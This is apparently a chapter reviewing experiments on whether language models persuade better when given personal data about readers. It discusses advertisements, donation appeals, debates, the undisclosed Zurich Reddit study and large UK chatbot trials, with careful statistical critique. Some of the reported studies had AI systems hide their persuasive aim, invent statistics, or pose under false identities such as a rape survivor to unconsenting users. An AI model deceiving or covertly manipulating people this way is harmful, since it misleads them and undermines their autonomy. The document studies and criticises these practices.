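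Knowing that an advertisement is personalized may weaken its effect less than a clumsy message does. Carrella and colleagues showed people political advertisements matched or mismatched to their level of openness, and warned some of them about the microtargeting. The matched advertisements kept their advantage over the mismatched ones despite the warning, but the warning could have made people trust both kinds less without changing the difference between them.

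## Messages written by language models for a particular reader

In the Facebook campaigns, designers had to produce each style of advertisement themselves, so they wrote for two broad kinds of person. A language model can write a separate message for every reader. Several experiments published in 2024 tested how much this helps, with seemingly conflicting results. In a review that year, Summerfield and colleagues noted that people rated messages from language models as more persuasive when the messages suited their personality. But none of the three studies that had measured people's opinions found a significant difference between personalized and generic messages.

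These early experiments used GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old, so the results mainly show how early chatbots used personal data. They are still worth examining because they seem to conflict more because of how researchers tested the messages than because of which model wrote them.

### Advertisements matched to personality and values

Matz and colleagues ran seven experiments with a total of 1,788 people. The first used the iPhone advertisements described earlier, and the others covered sneakers, exercise, climate policy and a weekend in Rome. The prompts were short and named a single trait or value. One asked for a political advertisement about climate change for people who care strongly about fairness, and the model wrote a speech about the harm to low-income communities. Its speech for people who value loyalty was about protecting the places and people they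 love.

Of the 33 effects the researchers tested, 30 were in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant. Matching messages to people's extraversion or openness worked fairly consistently, and matching them to agreeableness didn't work at all. But most of these tests compared messages written for different traits or values. The researchers measured how persuasive people found a message and how much they said they would pay or donate, not whether they had changed their minds.

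Matching a message to its reader had a weaker effect on willingness to pay when people saw only one version. In one experiment, 192 people looked at four iPhone advertisements one at a time. For each standard deviation increase in extraversion, people were willing to pay $33 more for the phone in the advertisement written for extraverts, after adjusting for their responses to the other three. In another experiment, 320 people each saw only one iPhone advertisement and one climate speech. They still rated matching messages as more persuasive, but they weren't willing to pay or donate significantly more. Extraverts in the first experiment may have noticed which advertisement sounded most like them, a comparison that people who saw only one couldn't make.

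The researchers also told some participants that an AI had written the advertisements, or that it had tailored them to personality. These participants still preferred the advertisements that matched their personality. However, participants answered on a scale between two advertisements, so the experiment couldn't have detected a loss of trust that affected both equally.

Only the final experiment included generic messages. The researchers already had personality scores for 297 people from the earlier experiments. For each person, they picked the trait on which that person was furthest from average and had GPT-3.5 write advertisements tailored to that trait for a weekend in Rome and for Nike sneakers. Each person saw a personalized and a generic advertisement for each product, in random order.

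In ratings of the first Rome advertisement each person saw, the personalized version scored 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale of effectiveness, and people who saw it were willing to pay $117 more for the trip. When the researchers compared each person's responses to both versions, the advantage fell to 0.24 points and $58. For sneakers, the differences were smaller and not statistically significant.

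The generic advertisements used for comparison were fairly weak. GPT-3.5 wrote five of them for each product in response to a request for just "a short ad", and each participant saw one at random. The experiment therefore measured the advantage over an average generic advertisement, not over the best of the five. The personalized advertisements may also have been longer, and some of their apparent gain may come from the extra detail. In the paper's examples, the generic Rome advertisement has about 70 words and the three personalized ones have about 95 to 120.

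### Political advertisements and human copywriters

Simchon and colleagues tested political advertisements on British participants. They used a language model to score ten real Facebook advertisements on their predicted appeal to people high in openness to experience. In two experiments, with 440 and 804 people, participants rated an advertisement as more persuasive if its score was closer to their own openness score. The researchers then had GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrite real advertisements in two versions, one for people high in openness and one for people low in it, and tested ten pairs from each model on about 800 people.

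For the real advertisements, each extra standard deviation of mismatch lowered the rating by 0.07 or 0.08 points on a five-point scale. The drop was 0.03 points for ChatGPT's versions and 0.01 for GPT-3's, which narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). The effect may have been larger for the real advertisements because they varied in subject as well as style. People high in openness tend to be more left-wing, so they may have preferred some advertisements because they agreed with them. When a model rewrites one advertisement in two styles, the subject stays the same, so political agreement can't explain a preference for one version over the other.

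Even the effect of ChatGPT's versions may be larger than a campaign should expect, because the researchers chose the ten pairs that differed most in their openness scores. They describe personalized advertisements as more effective than "nonpersonalized" ones, but they did not test a generic version of each one, so their results show only that people preferred advertisements that matched them more closely over those that matched them less.

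Simchon and colleagues also ran a simulation, in which replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match persuaded an extra 2,490 people in every 100,000. That many people could decide a close election, but the simulation counted people as persuaded if they rated an advertisement above the midpoint of the scale. Someone who already supports a party may find its advertisement very persuasive without changing her opinion or her vote, so the simulation doesn't estimate how many votes would change.

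Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, compared advertisements written by language models with ones written by human experts. In the first experiment, originally published in 2024, the advertisements targeted people high in openness or neuroticism. The 400 participants preferred the model's version 51.1% of the time, which was statistically indistinguishable from a tie. The second experiment, with 800 people, dropped the personality matching and used general techniques such as appeals to authority, popularity and scarcity. Participants preferred the model's version 59.1% of the time.

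The model did better against human writers when the advertisements weren't personalized than when they were. Personalization may not be the reason, because the second experiment also changed other things, such as including pictures. Neither figure measures how much personalization adds, because both compare the model's advertisements with human-written ones. The results suggest that a company could save money by using a language model for both kinds of advertisement.

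### Donation appeals for 24 kinds of reader

The cancer charity experiment by Caffier and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-4.5, and real money. The researchers sorted people into 24 groups by age, gender, politics and religiosity. GPT-4.5 and human writers then produced posts of up to 280 characters for each group, as well as generic posts.

In the experiment described earlier, personalized posts raised significantly more than generic ones in the second round but not in the first. GPT-4.5's posts were the same in both rounds, so they can't explain the change.

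The human writers did change between rounds, from 16 students with training in the behavioural sciences to 164 members of the public, who wrote the personalized posts for people like themselves and competed for a $10 bonus. The second group may have known better what would appeal to their readers, but the second round provided no reliable evidence that personalization helped human writers more than it helped GPT-4.5, and the different results in the two rounds could be due to chance.

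The experiment also can't show that personalization would increase charitable giving overall. Everyone saw two personalized posts, two generic ones and two written for the reverse of their profile, all on one page and each for a different charity. The personalized posts could have succeeded by drawing donations from the other charities. That would still help a charity competing for donations, but people who saw only personalized posts might give no more in total. The stakes were also tiny. The personalized posts' advantage in the second round was 2.6% of a ten-cent bonus, or about a quarter of a cent.

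### Putting a reader's details into GPT-4's prompt

To study political messages, Hackenburg and Margetts built a web application that put each reader's details into a prompt during the survey. The 8,587 American participants first gave their age, gender, ethnicity, education, religion, occupation, location, party, ideology and level of political engagement. The application then assigned about 64% of them to get a personalized message, 16% a generic one, 10% a message for the wrong profile and 10% no message.

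For each personalized message, the application chose one, three, five, seven or nine facts about the reader at random and inserted them into the prompt after the words "Person X has the following attributes". For messages with the wrong profile, it did the same with incorrect facts. This tested whether the fit with the reader mattered, or whether asking GPT-4 to tailor a message changed its writing in a way that worked on anyone. After reading the message, people answered five questions about the policy.

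The results on digital privacy show why it is useful to test messages written for the wrong profile. When GPT-4 argued against stronger privacy rights, its personalized messages moved opinion by 8.02 points, compared with 6.37 for generic ones, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Messages written for the wrong profile moved opinion by 8.03 points, so if the tailored messages really were better than the generic ones, their fit with the reader wasn't the reason. One possible reason is that the prompts for tailored messages told GPT-4 that it specialized in microtargeting, while the generic prompt called it only an expert in political persuasion.

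Across the four issues, personalized messages did 1.37 points worse than generic ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Judging by the reported *p*-value of 0.226, the true difference on a typical issue could plausibly be anything from a loss of 3.6 points to a gain of 0.8. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a gain of 2 or 3 points from this kind of personalization, but it doesn't rule out a gain of half a point.

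Giving GPT-4 more facts about the reader did not clearly help. Each additional fact raised the estimated effect by 0.13 points, or about 1 point between one fact and nine, but the increase was not distinguishable from zero. No particular fact was more useful than the others. Personalized messages persuaded people aged 46 or over more than younger people, but the researchers found no differences by gender, education, party, religion or political engagement. One significant result in six comparisons could easily be a coincidence.

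Readers barely noticed the personalization. Those who saw a personalized message were 4.3 percentage points more likely than those who saw a generic one to say it would appeal to someone "somewhat similar" to themselves, and 3 points more likely to think an AI had written it. The suspicion of AI can't explain much of the difference in persuasion, because even if the extra readers who suspected it had ignored the message completely, the average effect would have fallen by only about 0.2 points.

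Hackenburg and Margetts suggest two explanations besides the stereotyping discussed earlier. The best argument for a policy may depend on the policy and not on the reader, which would leave little to personalize. Or GPT-4 may have been wrong about what particular groups believe. They cite an evaluation of nine language models, none of which accurately reproduced the political opinions of 22 American demographic groups, even when asked to play a member of the group.

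### The same argument in different words

Argyle and colleagues reached a similar result in two experiments in May 2024, one with 1,862 Americans on immigration and the other with 1,819 on political topics and teachers' political views in schools. GPT-4 argued against each participant's existing view. For participants with neutral views, the researchers assigned a side at random in the education experiment, but a programming error made GPT-4 always argue for more immigration in the immigration experiment. Some people read a generic message, and others read one that GPT-4 wrote using details such as their age, religion, income and party. Two other groups had short conversations with GPT-4, and a control group read or talked about board games.

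Argyle and colleagues found effects of about 2.5 to 4 points for nearly all the approaches, with no clear advantage for personalization or conversation. They had expected personalized messages to do better than generic ones, and conversations to do better still. The weakest approach was often the one they had expected to work best, a conversation in which GPT-4 asked people about their own experiences. The results were similar for people who started out liberal, conservative or neutral. The experiments could reliably detect differences of about 2 points, so they could easily have missed a smaller gain from personalization.

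The researchers also found clear differences in wording between GPT-4's personalized and generic messages. But when they had another model, GPT-4o, sum up the main argument of each message in a sentence, the arguments were largely the same.

They wanted this similarity so that better arguments couldn't explain any advantage of personalized messages. But it limits what the null result can show. If GPT-4 gives a churchgoer and an atheist the same argument in different words, the experiment tests only a superficial kind of personalization. There is less to gain from choosing among messages when they resemble one another, as the formula for that choice showed. A persuader who picked a different argument for each reader might do better. However, a one-sentence summary may leave out differences in examples or emphasis that matter to readers.

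### The cost of a wrong profile

Personal data can be wrong or out of date, so a persuader who personalizes risks sending people the wrong message. In the experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts, messages written for the wrong profile moved opinion about 3.1 points less than generic ones on average. The gap was more than 7 points for both NATO and sanctions on China, but on digital privacy, messages for the wrong profile did no worse than generic ones.

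Suppose a message with the right profile would move a reader 1 point more than a generic one, and a message with the wrong profile would move them 3.1 points less. If the persuader has the right profile for a share *p* of readers, the average gain is

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 3.1

This is positive only if more than about 75% of the profiles are right. If a correct profile added only 0.43 points, the gain reported in the large chatbot experiments, at least 88% would have to be right. These thresholds are probably too high for most campaigns, because real records seldom get everything about a person wrong. Someone whose file lists an outdated job but the correct party and age may still get a suitable message.

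In the charity experiment, Caffier and colleagues found that the wrong profile lowered readers' ratings of GPT-4.5's posts but made no significant difference to their ratings of human-written ones. Perhaps GPT-4.5 relied more heavily on the profile, which would make a mistake easier to notice.

Writing posts for the wrong profile hurt donations less than ratings. In the first round, participants gave 3.8 percentage points more of their donations to correctly personalized posts than to posts for the wrong profile. But in the second round, posts for the wrong profile drew 11.0% of the bonus, almost the same as generic posts. A charity with those results would lose little by personalizing, even if much of its data were wrong.

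### The dispute over what a null result shows

In a letter responding to the GPT-4 study, Teeny and Matz argued that researchers should ask "when" and not "if" AI can enhance personalized persuasion. According to the reply by Hackenburg and Margetts, Teeny and Matz did not consider the null result conclusive because they thought GPT-4 hadn't personalized the messages enough and the demographic facts it used were too simple compared with psychological traits.

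Hackenburg and Margetts agreed that the result wasn't conclusive and accepted that the first reason might explain it. The plot that Teeny and Matz had used to support that reason was consistent with their own data, which showed only slight signs of personalization. They also denied having concluded that personalization doesn't work. They had claimed that giving a language model personal data is not guaranteed to make its messages more persuasive, and that making them more persuasive this way may require richer data and more complex methods than many people had expected.

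The disagreement is about which data matter, and the experiments by Matz and colleagues don't support a sharp contrast between psychological and demographic data. In their first test of the climate speeches, participants' political ideology, which campaigns can often buy or infer, predicted which speeches they preferred, with a standardized effect of 0.22. Three of the five moral values had effects between 0.17 and 0.25, and the other two had no clear effect. A long questionnaire about morality therefore predicted these preferences little better than a single question about politics.

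The psychological data in those experiments were also sometimes limited. Matz and colleagues originally wanted to give ChatGPT a full personality profile of each person in the final experiment, but it wrote one sentence for openness, one for extraversion and one for conscientiousness, so they went back to using one trait at a time. Language models of that period seem to have had trouble combining several facts about a person, whether psychological or demographic. That difficulty fits the first reason in the letter better than the second.

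Teeny and Matz are right that a null result from one model and one prompt can't show that personalization never works. But if they attribute each null result to data that were too simple, their view becomes hard to test unless they specify beforehand which data should be enough. Discussing their own results, Argyle and colleagues accept that harder-to-obtain information might work better, but say that anyone who finds such an effect should explain why the more common kinds of personalization didn't produce it.

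Hackenburg and Margetts also defended their study by noting that, unlike several studies Teeny and Matz had cited, it measured changes in opinion in a large randomized experiment. That makes it a better test of whether this way of using GPT-4 helps a campaign, but a larger sample would not help test what other prompts or models could do.

### Why the results differ

The table compares the experiments that seem to conflict.

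| Experiment | Personal data | Main comparison | Outcome | People | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues, final experiment | One personality trait | Generic advertisement | Ratings and willingness to pay | 297 | Gain for Rome, none clear for sneakers |
| Simchon and colleagues, ChatGPT versions | Openness | Less well matched advertisement | Ratings | About 800 | Small benefit |
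| Caffier and colleagues | Four demographic facts | Generic post | Donations and ratings | 658 and 642 | Gain in donations in one round of two |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | One to nine facts | Generic message | Opinion | 8,587 | No gain |
| Argyle and colleagues | Demographics and politics | Generic message | Change in opinion | 3,681 | No clear gain |

The type of personal data used doesn't explain the pattern well. Caffier and colleagues used only demographic facts, including politics and religiosity, and found a gain in donations in one round, while Matz and colleagues used personality and found no clear gain for sneakers. The choice of comparison matters more, because the benefit Simchon and colleagues found may come entirely from avoiding a bad match.

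The choice of outcome could explain much of the rest. Simchon and colleagues defend their use of ratings by citing a meta-analysis in which perceived persuasiveness correlated at 0.41 with attitudes or intentions. That correlation justifies treating ratings as evidence, but it also means that a small difference in ratings predicts an even smaller difference in opinion. Ratings of ChatGPT's advertisements fell by 0.03 points for each standard deviation of mismatch. If the standard deviation is 1 point for ratings and 30 points for opinions on a 0 to 100 scale, the expected change in opinion is 0.03 × 0.41 × 30, or about 0.4 points.

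Even that may be too high, because people tend to find messages they already agree with persuasive, which contributes to the correlation. But neither political experiment could have reliably detected a gain of 0.4 points. With two groups and a single measurement of opinion, researchers would need nearly 90,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. They would need fewer if they also measured opinions beforehand, as Argyle and colleagues did. The small benefits in ratings are therefore compatible with the null results for opinions.

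The subject of the message probably matters too. Matz and colleagues suggest that a trip can be personalized in more ways than a pair of shoes. An advertisement for Rome can offer nightlife to an extravert and a lie-in to someone who dislikes planning, and both are good reasons to go. A message about NATO has to persuade readers of a position that some of them reject, and there may be only a few good arguments for it. That difference would help explain why personalization looks more useful in marketing than in politics, but no experiment covered here compared the two with the same people, data and outcome.

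### What has changed since 2024

Newer experiments have not shown that better models make personalized messages much more persuasive. Charity posts written by GPT-4.5 had mixed results, and tailored advertisements for a *Guardian* article did not significantly increase engagement. None of these experiments used models from 2026, so they can't rule out a larger gain from the latest ones.

Researchers are increasingly studying when personalization helps. Kellogg Insight reports that Teeny and Matz have created a framework for studying how people use generative AI for personalized persuasion. *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion* (2026) presents a framework of this kind, which classifies studies by design choices such as the source and type of personal data. *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* (2026) examines the role of subject matter. Both approaches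 could make it easier to predict where personalization should increase persuasion, a question the exchange of letters left unsettled.

A single written message may also make poor use of the information a model has about someone. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (2025) suggests that conversations may have an advantage over one-off messages, partly because a model can personalize its replies as it goes. Argyle and colleagues found no such advantage in their short conversations, but in the debates run by Salvi and colleagues, personal data gave GPT-4 a narrowly significant advantage.

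## Debates in which the opponent knows who you are

*Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports an error in the test behind that narrow advantage, which compared GPT-4 with personal data to GPT-4 without it. The corrected difference is not statistically significant. The correction matters because the debates are still among the best-known evidence that a language model can exploit personal information in conversation.

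### How the debates worked

Salvi and colleagues recruited 900 Americans and ran 600 debates on 30 propositions, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Participants first answered a short survey about their demographics and politics. A website then randomly assigned each of them a topic, a side and an opponent, either another participant or GPT-4. In half of the debates, one debater could see the other's survey answers. When that debater was GPT-4, the researchers prompted it to use the information "astutely" to make its arguments more convincing.

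Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before they learned which side they would argue. They then had four minutes to make an opening argument, three to rebut their opponent and three to conclude. Afterwards they rated the proposition again. The outcome measure was how far the final rating favoured the opponent's side, adjusted for the first rating.

Every participant had an opponent, so the study can't show how much a debate moves opinion compared with no debate. Its baseline is a debate between two humans who know nothing about each other, and the table compares the other three kinds of opponent with it.

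| Opponent | Change in the odds of greater agreement with the opponent | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

Only GPT-4 with personal data did significantly better than the baseline. In a simpler analysis, people moved 0.36 of a point further towards its position than towards a human opponent's, which equals 9 points on a 0 to 100 scale.

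Much of that gap reflects how badly the human debaters did. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the paper, reported that people who debated a human moved an average of 0.22 of a point away from their opponent, while those who debated personalized GPT-4 moved 0.14 of a point towards it. With 150 debates and a standard deviation of 1.18, the standard error of the 0.14-point shift is about 0.10, so the true shift may be zero. The researchers suspect that participants partly persuaded themselves, because they wrote their own opening arguments before reading their opponent's.

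Human debaters also had handicaps that GPT-4 did not. Many had to defend a position they didn't hold, and those with a profile of their opponent had to read it during the timed debate. Among opponents who believed what they were arguing, personalized GPT-4 still did better than humans, but the interval ran from +6.2% to +367.3%. These handicaps complicate any comparison between GPT-4 and people, but they don't affect a comparison of GPT-4 with and without data.

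On the ten topics about which people held the strongest opinions, the advantage of personalized GPT-4 over humans was 64.2% and not statistically significant. This is only weak evidence that strong opinions protect people from persuasion, because each group of ten topics contains only a third of the debates.

### What "64.4% of the time" means

The paper also states its main result as personalized GPT-4 being more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time, excluding ties. This is the same finding as the 81.2% higher odds, since an odds ratio of 1.812 gives 1.812 ÷ 2.812 = 0.644.

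Suppose people either end up agreeing with their opponent or don't, and 30% agree after debating a human. The odds of agreement are then 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or 0.43. Multiplying those odds by 1.812 gives 0.78, which means 43.7% would agree after debating personalized GPT-4.

If we randomly pair people who debated GPT-4 with people who debated a human, only the person who debated GPT-4 agrees with their opponent in 30.6% of pairs, and only the person who debated a human does in 16.9%. The remaining 52.5% are ties, in which both agree or neither does. The first kind of pair outnumbers the second by 1.81 to 1. This equals the odds ratio, as the statistician Newson notes it always does for yes-or-no outcomes. Excluding ties, GPT-4 is the more persuasive opponent in 64.4% of pairs.

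The conversion is only approximate on a five-point scale. If ratings after debates with humans were spread evenly over the five points, personalized GPT-4 would win about 62% of the pairs that weren't ties. Counting each tie as half a win would lower this to about 60%.

In the example, GPT-4 wins over 46% more people than human debaters do, and that percentage depends on the starting rate. *GPT-4 neural network provides more convincing answers than humans during dialogue* (Aliyeva, 2025) wrongly reported that GPT-4 was 64% more effective than real people. eWeek's *'Fascinating and Terrifying'* reported in its headline that AI won 64% of online arguments, although the article mentioned that the figure covered only clear results. Nobody judged who won the debates, and GPT-4 never competed with a human for the same listener.

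### The comparison that isolates personalization

Based on the table, personalization increased GPT-4's odds by 48.7% (1.812 ÷ 1.219 = 1.487). The paper originally reported a *p*-value of 0.04 for this difference and concluded that personalized GPT-4 strongly outperformed the plain version. The 2024 preprint had made the same claim.

In the correction, Salvi and colleagues give a *p*-value of 0.07 and a confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. They now say that this comparison alone can't establish that personalization gives GPT-4 any further advantage, and they advise caution about attributing all of GPT-4's lead over humans to personalization.

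The correction doesn't affect that lead. It also doesn't show that personal data are useless, because 48.7% remains the best estimate of what they added. The evidence for a gain was weak at *p* = 0.04 and is slightly weaker at 0.07. The original conclusion doesn't follow from the table. GPT-4 beats humans significantly with personal data but not without them, but those two estimates don't differ significantly from each other.

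The interval is wide enough to include both a large effect of personalization and a very small one. By a standard conversion, a 48.7% increase in the odds equals about 0.22 standard deviations, or 6.6 points on a 0 to 100 scale if opinions have a standard deviation of 30 points. A gain of 0.43 points, as in the large chatbot experiments, would raise the odds by only about 3%, which is also well inside the interval. To have an 80% chance of detecting even the larger gain, the researchers would have needed about 350 debates with each version of GPT-4 instead of 150.

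The corrected paper still concludes that GPT-4 uses personal information more effectively than humans do. Access to this information raised GPT-4's odds by 48.7% and lowered the human debaters' odds by 15.7%, but neither change was statistically significant. A rough calculation from the published intervals gives a *p*-value of about 0.05 for the difference between the two changes, which is only slightly stronger evidence than the withdrawn claim had. The humans also had limited time to read the profiles, which may have contributed to the difference.

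If the data did help, it is unclear why. Salvi and colleagues found almost no difference in style between GPT-4's arguments with and without the data, and they suspect that the data instead changed which issues it raised. The magazine Reason describes one such pair of debates about a universal basic income. GPT-4 stressed economic growth and the freedom to invest in skills and businesses when debating a white Republican man, and a safety net and economic justice when debating a black Democratic woman. This is a bigger change than in the personalization that Argyle and colleagues studied, where GPT-4 mostly reworded the same argument for each person. But one pair of debates can't show how often GPT-4 did this.

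Other researchers often cite the figure of about 81% as the effect of personalization. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), written before the correction, quotes the preprint's 81.7% as a higher "chance" of increasing agreement and treats it as evidence of the power of personalization. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), which appeared after the correction, reports an 81.2% increase in the probability of persuasion with personalization and uses that figure to decide how many people to recruit. Both papers mistake odds for probability, and both credit personal data with an advantage that also includes the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4. *Sensed but Not Told* cites the study more carefully, only as a case in which GPT-4 with demographic data outperformed human debaters.

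### Personal data and invented statistics

*Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025) tested personalization and fabricated statistics as separate persuasion techniques. In the study, 33 people debated GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, on fairly uncontroversial topics such as whether governments should limit space tourism. Participants argued for the side they already favoured. Each took part in four kinds of debate and also read two prewritten arguments, one by a human and one by the model.

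In the plain debates, the model received the person's opinion and tried to change it. In the personalized debates, it also received the person's age, gender, profession, education, country and scores on a short personality test. In a third kind, it was allowed to make up realistic statistics and sources. The last kind combined personal data with invented statistics and used three copies of the model, which discussed each reply in private before one of them wrote it.

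| Debate | Average shift towards the model on a seven-point scale | Share of people who moved towards the model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.78 | 42.7% |
| Personalized | 0.48 | 34.0% |
| Invented statistics | 0.82 | 43.5% |
| Both, with three copies of the model | 1.15 | 51.0% |

Debates with personal data alone had a smaller average shift than the plain debates, those with invented statistics alone had almost the same shift, and those with both had the largest. But each average has a margin of error of about 0.46 points, which is more than the difference between the plain debates and any other group. The experiment is too small to establish that personalization reduced persuasion or that the combination increased it.

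Even a larger experiment with this design couldn't show that personal data make false statistics more persuasive, because the combined version also gave the model a chance to plan. A fair test would let the three copies of the model plan together in every kind of debate. The paper's headline comparison, 51% for the combined version against 32% for the human-written argument, is confounded further because the first was an interactive debate and the second was a text to read.

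Timm and colleagues offer a plausible reason why personalization might backfire. The model had about 200 words for each reply, and in the personalized debates it used many of them to sympathize with people and restate their opinions, which left less room for facts. Its invented statistics could also be poorly suited to the person. When debating someone who wanted companies to disclose their effects on the climate, the model cited the cost of disclosure to those companies, which is unlikely to worry a supporter of regulation. A planning stage might correct both faults by picking one or two relevant facts about the person and building the evidence around them.

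### An undisclosed experiment on Reddit

Participants in these debates knew they were in a study, but researchers at the University of Zurich tested personalization on people who did not. The test took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A user who finds a reply convincing awards it a "delta".

According to the researchers' extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, they replied to 1,061 posts between November 2024 and March 2025 from accounts that didn't reveal the use of AI. They randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions:

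- In the generic condition, language models saw only the title and text of the post.
- In the personalized condition, they also had the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. Another model had guessed these from the user's last 100 posts and comments.
- In the "community aligned" condition, the reply came from a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had earned deltas in the past.

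The software drafted 16 replies to each post, and a model picked the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked each reply for harmful content.

Personalized replies earned a delta 18.0% of the time, generic ones 16.8%, community-aligned ones 9.0% and ordinary users' replies 2.7%. The abstract emphasizes the comparison with humans, placing the personalized replies in the 99th percentile of users and describing this as approaching thresholds that experts associate with existential risks from AI. The 2.7% includes every direct reply, however casual, while each AI reply was selected from 16 drafts. The percentile is a fairer comparison, because it covers only users with at least 30 comments in the previous year.

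The personalization gain was only 1.2 percentage points. If the three groups were about equal in size, the true figure could plausibly range from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 10. The odds rose by about 9%, with a range of roughly −40% to +95%. The Reddit results are therefore compatible both with no gain and with the 48.7% gain estimated from the debates.

The researchers excluded posts that users later deleted, which left only 478 of the 1,061. If the kind of reply affected whether people deleted their posts, the remaining groups may not be comparable, even though the original assignment was random.

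The "generic" replies were also not fully generic, because they answered a post in which the user had explained, often at length, why they held their opinion. In the debates, GPT-4 without personal data could likewise read its opponents' arguments. Both experiments therefore measured what demographic facts add when the persuader already has more directly relevant information, which makes a small gain less surprising.

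The users had not consented, and the researchers planned to tell the forum only afterwards. When they told it in 2025, the moderators publicly condemned the experiment. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments, and some of the accounts had claimed false identities, including those of a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. The University of Zurich's ethics committee had approved the study, but the researchers decided not to publish it after the outcry. The percentages in the extended abstract have therefore never been peer-reviewed as part of a full paper.

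### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the debates with a newer model, both with and without personal data. The closest experiments vary other factors. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports on 18,978 conversations in which AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The paper attributes the advantage to how much information the AI could supply quickly. After coaching, human experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length.

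In the 2024 debates, the prompt limited GPT-4 without personal data to one or two sentences at each stage, so it had little chance to use the advantage that newer systems seem to rely on. Without that limit, it would probably have done better, and personalization would have been measured against a stronger baseline.

*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for personalization, though not from a debate. An AI adviser argued for a ranking of options that the researchers had chosen in advance, regardless of what the participant preferred. When the adviser used personal context, participants' own rankings moved further towards the adviser's. Matching their conversational style had no significant effect. Participants noticed the use of personal context but moved anyway, and they did not consider the adviser any more trustworthy or competent. The adviser presented no new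 evidence, so the effect seems to come from connecting the same case to the person's situation. That may be easier when someone is weighing options than when they have just spent ten minutes defending one side of an argument.

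## Large experiments that gave chatbots personal data

Salvi and colleagues ran far too few debates to measure a gain of a point or less. In December 2025, *Science* published a much larger test by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. They collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 adults in the UK, using 19 language models and 707 political issues. Chatbots without personal data moved opinion by 8.5 points on average, and personal data added another 0.43.

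### How the experiments worked

Participants first rated a policy, such as reaching net zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. They answered three questions on scales from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. Most then chatted with a language model that was told to persuade them of a particular position without revealing that aim. These conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. Most of the control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic, such as dogs or working from home. Everyone then rated the policy again.

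The researchers ran three studies with more than 91,000 persuasive conversations. They randomly assigned which model each person talked to, which of eight persuasion strategies the model's prompt contained, and whether the system had the person's data. About half the conversations were personalized. The other half used the same models and strategies, so comparing the two halves shows what the data added. Chatbots without the data could still respond to what people typed.

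### Three ways of using the data

The simplest method was to put the data in the chatbot's prompt. In the first study, the prompt contained the person's initial rating and written reasons, with an instruction to use the reasons to tailor the replies. If someone opposed net zero because of her heating bills, the chatbot could discuss heating bills from its first message. The second and third studies added nine facts: age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in the initial opinion, and how important the person considered the issue.

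In the second study, the researchers also fine-tuned some models by training them further to imitate the chatbots in 9,270 conversations from the first study. They chose conversations in which people's views had shifted more than their initial opinions and backgrounds would predict. About half of these examples included personal data. But the original chatbots had seen only a rating and some reasons, so imitating them couldn't teach a model how to use someone's age or party.

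The most elaborate method used a reward model, a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move the listener. At each turn, the chatbot drafted 12 or 20 replies and the system sent the highest-scoring one. In personalized conversations, the reward model also had the person's data, so it could score replies differently for a young Green voter and an older Conservative. However, all the drafts followed the persuasion strategy that the researchers had assigned at random, so the reward model usually couldn't choose statistics for one person and a story for another.

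### A gain of about 5%

The paper's supplement gives a separate estimate for each combination of study, chatbot and training. The researchers trained some of the chatbots for conversation themselves, starting from open models, and used others as their developers had released them. The first study has two sets of results because its participants had two conversations.

| Study | Who trained the chatbot | Extra training for persuasion | Gain from personal data, in points | 95% confidence interval |
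|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, first conversation | Researchers | None | 0.06 | −0.54 to 0.66 |
| 1, first conversation | Developers | None | −0.06 | −0.77 to 0.65 |
| 1, second conversation | Developers | None | 0.62 | 0.23 to 1.01 |
| 2 | Researchers | None | 0.25 | −0.43 to 0.93 |
| 2 | Researchers | Fine-tuning | 0.02 | −0.81 to 0.85 |
| 2 | Researchers | Reward model | 0.89 | 0.02 to 1.77 |
| 2 | Researchers | Both | 0.94 | 0.06 to 1.81 |
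| 2 | Developers | None | −0.20 | −1.55 to 1.16 |
| 2 | Developers | Reward model | 0.78 | −0.60 to 2.17 |
| 3 | Developers | None | 0.77 | 0.12 to 1.42 |
| 3 | Developers | Reward model | 0.35 | −0.32 to 1.01 |
| All | | | 0.43 | 0.22 to 0.64 |

As Hackenburg and colleagues emphasize, no method had an estimated effect above 1 point, but seven of the eleven confidence intervals extend beyond 1 point, so a particular method could have a somewhat larger effect. The average effect is much more certain, and is clearly above zero and almost certainly below 1 point.

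The table gives little reason to prefer one method. The eleven estimates differ about as much as they would by chance if the true gain were 0.43 points in every row. Weighted by precision, the four estimates with a reward model average 0.67 points and the other seven average 0.36, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The gain averaged 0.36 points in the first study, when the chatbots had only the initial rating and reasons, and 0.49 in the later studies, which added nine facts. That difference could also easily be due to chance.

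A few people dropped out before giving their final rating. In the third study, the dropout rate was slightly higher for personalized conversations (3.6%) than for generic ones (3.0%). Assuming that everyone who left kept their initial opinion lowers the average gain only slightly, from 0.43 to 0.41 points.

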